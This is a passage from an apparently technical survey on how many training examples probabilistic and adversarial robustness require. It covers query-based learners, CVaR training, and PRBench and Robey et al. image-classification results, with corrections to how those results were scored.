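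The factor 1/ρ also limits this result. With 25 flips, once ρ is below about 4 × 10^(−12), the bound of 1,450/ρ examples exceeds the adversarial lower bound and no longer establishes a gap. If all patterns of at most 25 flips are equally likely, each has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−24), and the two robust risks are equal for any ρ smaller than that.

Some dependence on 1/ρ is unavoidable. Suppose all 2^p patterns of flips are equally likely, so that g(x) is independent of x. Then h errs on the same share of perturbations, R(h), at every input, and it is robust exactly when its ordinary risk is at most ρ. Two conjunctions that disagree on a region of probability slightly above 2ρ cannot be told apart until an example falls in that region, which takes on the order of 1/ρ examples. In this case 7,200 examples are enough at ρ = 0.01, while the bound from Markov's inequality is 145,000.

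### Learners that can ask about nearby inputs

The adversarial lower bounds rely on the learner not knowing the true labels of inputs near its training examples. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies two ways to provide this information.

With a label query, the learner chooses a point near a training example and receives its true label. Even with these queries, the learner still needs exponentially many examples or queries for general conjunctions, which may require some bits to be 0. Under the uniform distribution, a learner with 2^b random examples and 2^(b−1) queries can still fail. There are 2^(4b) ways to choose the required values in two conjunctions of 2b bits each, and each label of 0 rules out at most 2^(2b+1) of these pairs, so most pairs remain possible. At b = 25, about 33 million examples and 17 million queries are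 not enough.

Label queries are much more useful for probabilistic robustness. As in the earlier procedure, the learner can run ERM on 1/ρ random perturbations of each training example, but it now asks for the true label of each perturbed copy. By the finite-class bound, about 3,600 examples with 100 queries each are enough for the class of all conjunctions of 100 bits at ρ = 0.01 and ε = δ = 0.05. This works for every input distribution, including the one in which the first two bits always agree, because the queries provide the labels missing from the training data.

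An equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a hypothesis and a training example, and is told whether the hypothesis agrees with the true rule everywhere within a given radius of that example. If they disagree, the learner receives a counterexample. When the radius equals the adversary's budget, the learner can robustly learn conjunctions on every distribution with on the order of (p + log(1/δ))/ε examples and as many queries. It starts with a conjunction of all 2p possible conditions, and each counterexample removes at least one that is not in the true rule. For p = 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes about 2,260 examples and at most 2,460 queries, whatever the budget.

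If the radius is even one flip smaller than the budget, learning on every distribution becomes impossible again. Suppose every training example is the string of all zeros, and the true rule requires either the first b bits or the first b + 1 bits to be 1. The two rules agree on all strings with fewer than b ones, so no string within the smaller radius distinguishes them, but an adversary with b flips can reach a string where they differ.

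Both kinds of query are hard to provide in practice. Label queries require someone to label artificial inputs, and Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which handwritten characters generated for labelling often looked meaningless to people. Answering equivalence queries requires searching for inputs where the classifier disagrees with the true label, which requires access to the true labels near every training example.

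### Why the 2026 bounds still hold

The optimal rates of Hanneke and Shaeiri and of Montasser apply to the original-label definition. The hard problem for 25 flips is easy under that definition. The conjunction of all 100 bits assigns the label 1 only to the all-ones string. Its robust risk with original labels is below 3 × 10^(−7), because only inputs with at least 75 ones are within 25 flips of that string. A learner can therefore output this conjunction without any data and nearly match the benchmark. With true labels, the same classifier fails on more than half of all inputs.

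The proofs also depend on using original labels. With true labels, a training example doesn't determine the labels of its perturbations, so a hypothesis that fits the example may still err at the witness. The counting proof relies on this being impossible.

If no allowed perturbation changes the true label of any input that occurs in the data, the two definitions coincide and the 2026 rates apply to both. Monotone conjunctions of p bits have VC dimension p, so in this case a vote learns them robustly from order (p + log(1/δ))/ε examples, however many bits the adversary may flip. The exponential lower bounds therefore require data close enough to the true boundary for perturbations to cross it.

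## What experiments show about data, accuracy and robustness

The theorems compare learners on classes and distributions chosen for the proofs. The distribution of real images is unknown, but researchers can vary the number of training images and measure how accuracy changes.

### Varying the number of training images

Schmidt and colleagues, who proved the gap for Gaussian data, ran such an experiment in 2018 on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They trained networks on random subsets of increasing size and recorded the best test accuracy for each size and attack strength. Accuracy on unperturbed images levelled off with less training data than accuracy under attack did. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels reduced the data needed for robustness, much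 as rounding does in their binary model.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on robust accuracy. More training data reliably increased robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The same architectures could fit their training images robustly, so lack of capacity does not explain the poor results on new images. They also found directions in image space that contain only a tiny share of the variation between images but are enough for good ordinary accuracy. A small perturbation can overwrite the information in these directions, so a robust classifier has to learn from other features.

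Their theorem gives an extreme example of this. Each input has p coordinates. The first p − 1 are random signs, and an unknown function of them determines the label. The last coordinate has the same sign as the label but a small size η. A classifier that reads only the last coordinate is always right on unperturbed inputs and needs no training data. An adversary who can shift the input by η sets this coordinate to 0, so predicting the label then requires learning the unknown function. With a million examples and p = 27, every learner has an average robust accuracy below 51%. This is consistent with the bounds for votes, because the class of all such functions has VC dimension 2^(p−1).

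Probabilistic robustness avoids the need for an enormous sample only at some noise levels. Suppose shifts are uniform in a ball of radius γ < 1, again with p = 27. If η is between 0.43γ and γ, fewer than 1% of shifts change the sign of the last coordinate, so the classifier that needs no data is robust at ρ = 0.01. If η is much smaller than γ/√p, random shifts hide the last coordinate too, and the learner again needs an enormous sample.

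Other studies consider data alongside other resources, such as computation and model size. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to fit formulas that predict robustness from model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images.

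These experiments support the claim that adversarial training of a single network benefits from more data than ordinary training does. They do not test votes over many networks or measure accuracy at a tolerance ρ. No published experiment seems to vary the training set and compare all three goals.

### Training on the worst random perturbations

Robey and colleagues compare the three goals experimentally at a fixed training set size. To train for probabilistic robustness, they minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a convex upper bound on the probabilistic loss. CVaR is the average loss over the worst share ρ of an input's perturbations.

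Suppose 95 of 100 perturbations have loss 0.1 and the other 5 have loss 2. At ρ = 0.05, the value at risk is 0.1, because only 5% of the losses are higher. CVaR is 2, the average of those 5 losses. CVaR is never below the value at risk, but it penalises errors that the tolerance allows.

When the loss is 0 or 1 and the share of errors is s, CVaR equals min(s/ρ, 1). This is one of the gradual losses that a proper learner can minimise with order d log(1/ρ)/ε² examples. Networks train on a smooth loss, so this bound does not apply to them directly.

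To compute CVaR, Robey and colleagues use the formula

CVaR = min over α of { α + (1/ρ) · E[ max(loss − α, 0) ] },

where the average E is over random perturbations. For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It draws 20 random perturbations of each image and computes their losses.
2. It raises an image's α if more than a share ρ of these losses reach it, and lowers α if fewer do. It repeats these two steps several times with new draws.
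3. It adjusts the network to reduce the losses above α. Perturbations with losses below α have no effect.

If ρ is 1 or more, α keeps falling until every loss is above it. All perturbations then count equally, and the method becomes ordinary training on the average loss over 20 noisy copies.

### The 2022 image results

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10, allowing pixel changes of up to 8/255. Their adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an image in the direction that increases the loss and keeps it within the allowed range. The table gives percentages of test images.

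| Training method | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy at ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| ERM with random noise | 94.21 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

CVaR training achieves the easier goal, robustness to most perturbations, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. At ρ = 0.01, the network withstands at least 99% of sampled perturbations on 88.55% of images, but an adversarial attack still succeeds on more than 99% of images. Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over all other methods on this measure, but their table shows a lead of 5.65 points over the next best method, a form of adversarial training.

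The pattern is similar on SVHN, where CVaR training reaches 91.74% at ρ = 0.01 and 3.11% under attack, compared with 83.82% and 44.89% for PGD. On MNIST the two methods are almost equal at ρ = 0.01, with 98.54% for CVaR and 98.34% for PGD, but under attack CVaR reaches only 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD.

Every method used the full training set, so these experiments do not measure sample complexity, the number of images each method would need to reach a given accuracy. A method that scores higher on the same data might need fewer samples, but its score could also reflect a better optimiser or an easier target.

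The ρ used in training also differs from the tolerance used in testing. Robey and colleagues chose the training ρ by cross-validation from eight values between 0.01 and 4. At four of these values, those of 1 or more, the method trains on the average loss. They were surprised to find that larger values tended to give higher accuracy at the tested tolerances, and suggested that training may be unstable when ρ is small. The results may therefore come more from averaging over many noisy copies than from concentrating on the worst ones.

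### How many perturbations per image

Checking robustness at a tolerance ρ involves sampling random perturbations of each image, as well as the images themselves. If a classifier errs on 1% of an image's perturbations, it makes no error in 300 random draws with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. Concluding with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 draws without an error. In general, the number needed is about 3/ρ, so a tolerance of one in a million takes about three million draws per image.

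Robey and colleagues tested each image with 100 draws and counted it as robust at ρ = 0.01 if the network made at most one error. An image with a true failure rate of 2% passes this test 40% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% fails it 9% of the time. The test is weak evidence about any single image, but the overall score is more reliable because few images are close to the limit. Only about 2% of images had between two and five errors with the CVaR network, compared with 5% for ERM.

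In training, a set of 20 sampled perturbations includes at least one of the worst 1% only 18% of the time. The algorithm draws new samples on each of its 115 passes through the data, so it samples at least 2,300 perturbations of every image in total, but each network update uses 20 per image.

Learning does not require certainty about each image. The earlier argument for ERM at ρ = 0.01 still works with 20 perturbed copies of each example instead of 100, but it requires about 3.5 times as many labelled examples. Adding more perturbed copies cannot provide information about kinds of images missing from the training set.

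### A benchmark of 229 models

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on seven image datasets and ten architectures. The methods included ERM, training with random noise, CVaR and several forms of adversarial training. Most of the adversarial methods penalise differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. A new variant, KL-PGD, searches for the perturbations that change the output most, then trains on them with the usual loss. AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the misclassified perturbed image with the largest surrounding region of errors.

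They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually by more than methods designed for that purpose. This conclusion depends on how they score robustness. They compute accuracy at tolerance ρ only over test images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation, so a network can score well even if it misclassifies many unperturbed images. Multiplying the score by accuracy on unperturbed images gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without perturbation and under at least 99% of perturbations.

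The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 after this correction, at about the noise level used in training. The attack is Carlini and Wagner's, which is stronger than PGD against some networks. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Unperturbed accuracy | Published score at ρ = 0.01 | Share of all images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.85 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 0.00 |
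| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 0.02 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 49.18 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 47.06 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 84.8 | 47.39 |

PGD scores three points higher than noise training on the published measure but seven points lower on the share of all images. Zhang and colleagues exclude ordinary errors because they do not regard a consistently wrong answer as robust. But the 2022 score already counts such an answer as a failure, because it requires the correct label on at least 99% of perturbations. Probabilistically robust risk is defined over all inputs, so the share of all images is the closer measure for comparing learners by that risk.

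The corrected figures also cast doubt on the 2022 noise-training baseline. In the 2022 experiment, adding noise barely improved on ERM at ρ = 0.01, while in PRBench it adds four points and exceeds CVaR. Noise training is also faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD and 61 for CVaR. Robey and colleagues had described their CVaR method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

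Adversarial training has an advantage when the test noise is much stronger than the training noise. At about four times the training radius, the PGD network correctly classifies 94.85% of random perturbations of the images it gets right, compared with 70.48% for the network trained on uniform noise. After the same correction for ordinary errors, the figures are 79.5% and 66.4%. Training on Gaussian noise gives 79.6%, about the same as adversarial training.

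Large pre-trained networks do better even without robust training. A large vision transformer trained with ERM classifies 94.9% of CIFAR-10 images both correctly and robustly at ρ = 0.01, though its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is only 0.42%. Pre-training adds data, but the architecture also differs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of data.

### Generalisation gaps and what the bounds assume

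Zhang and colleagues also measured the generalisation gap, the difference between a method's scores on training and test images. For PGD, accuracy under attack is 25 points higher on the training images. For ERM, the gap is zero because accuracy under attack is zero on both sets, so a small gap does not show that a method is accurate under attack.

The gaps in average accuracy under random noise are 11.4 points for PGD, 6.2 for ERM, 4.8 for noise training and 3.9 for CVaR. These cannot be the amounts by which training scores exceed the published test scores, because PGD's test score is already 99.63%. The gaps presumably also include ordinary errors.

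To explain the gaps, Zhang and colleagues use uniform stability, which measures how much a trained network's loss can change when one training example changes. For N examples and T training steps, their bound on the gap for adversarial training is

1/N + (2L² + N·L·J)·T / (S(N − 1)).

L limits how fast the loss changes with the network's weights, and S limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes. J allows for jumps in the gradient when a different perturbation becomes the worst one. As N grows, the term with J approaches LJT/S instead of zero, so the bound cannot show that any amount of data, however large, is enough. For noise training J is zero, so the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N for a fixed T.

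Zhang and colleagues claim that J is also absent for CVaR, but their proof does not establish this. It shows that the gradients at two settings of the weights differ by at most a constant, whereas smoothness requires the difference to shrink to zero as the settings approach each other. The gradient of max(loss − α, 0) jumps when the loss crosses α, which is the kind of behaviour J describes.

The theorem also assumes that the network's own gradients change smoothly and that the step size shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. ResNet-18 has units whose gradients change abruptly, and the experiments kept the step size constant for the first 75 of 100 passes through the data. Even if all the assumptions held, a larger upper bound for adversarial training would not prove that its gap is larger.

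### A follow-up in 2026

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) start from a lower bound on the share of random perturbations that a network classifies correctly. They state it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality: the share of errors is at most the average loss under noise, divided by the smallest loss at which the network errs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this smallest loss is at least ln 2, because a network that errs gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2. With the denominator fixed, improving the bound means minimising the average loss under noise, as noise training does.

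Their algorithm instead trains on perturbed images sampled to be close to the original and high in loss, and gives slightly less weight to the highest losses. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raises accuracy under the strongest random noise tested from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%, but lowers accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. On CIFAR-100 with a wider network, accuracy under random noise rises from 58.99% to 67.12%, and accuracy under attack falls from 24.04% to 17.26%.

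The comparison leaves out noise training, the strongest method at ρ = 0.01 in the corrected PRBench table. It is also unclear how much the weights contribute. In Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's example setting, a loss of 10 reduces an image's weight by only 1%. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowers accuracy under the strongest noise by 3.14 points for the wider network but raises it by 0.05 points for ResNet-18.
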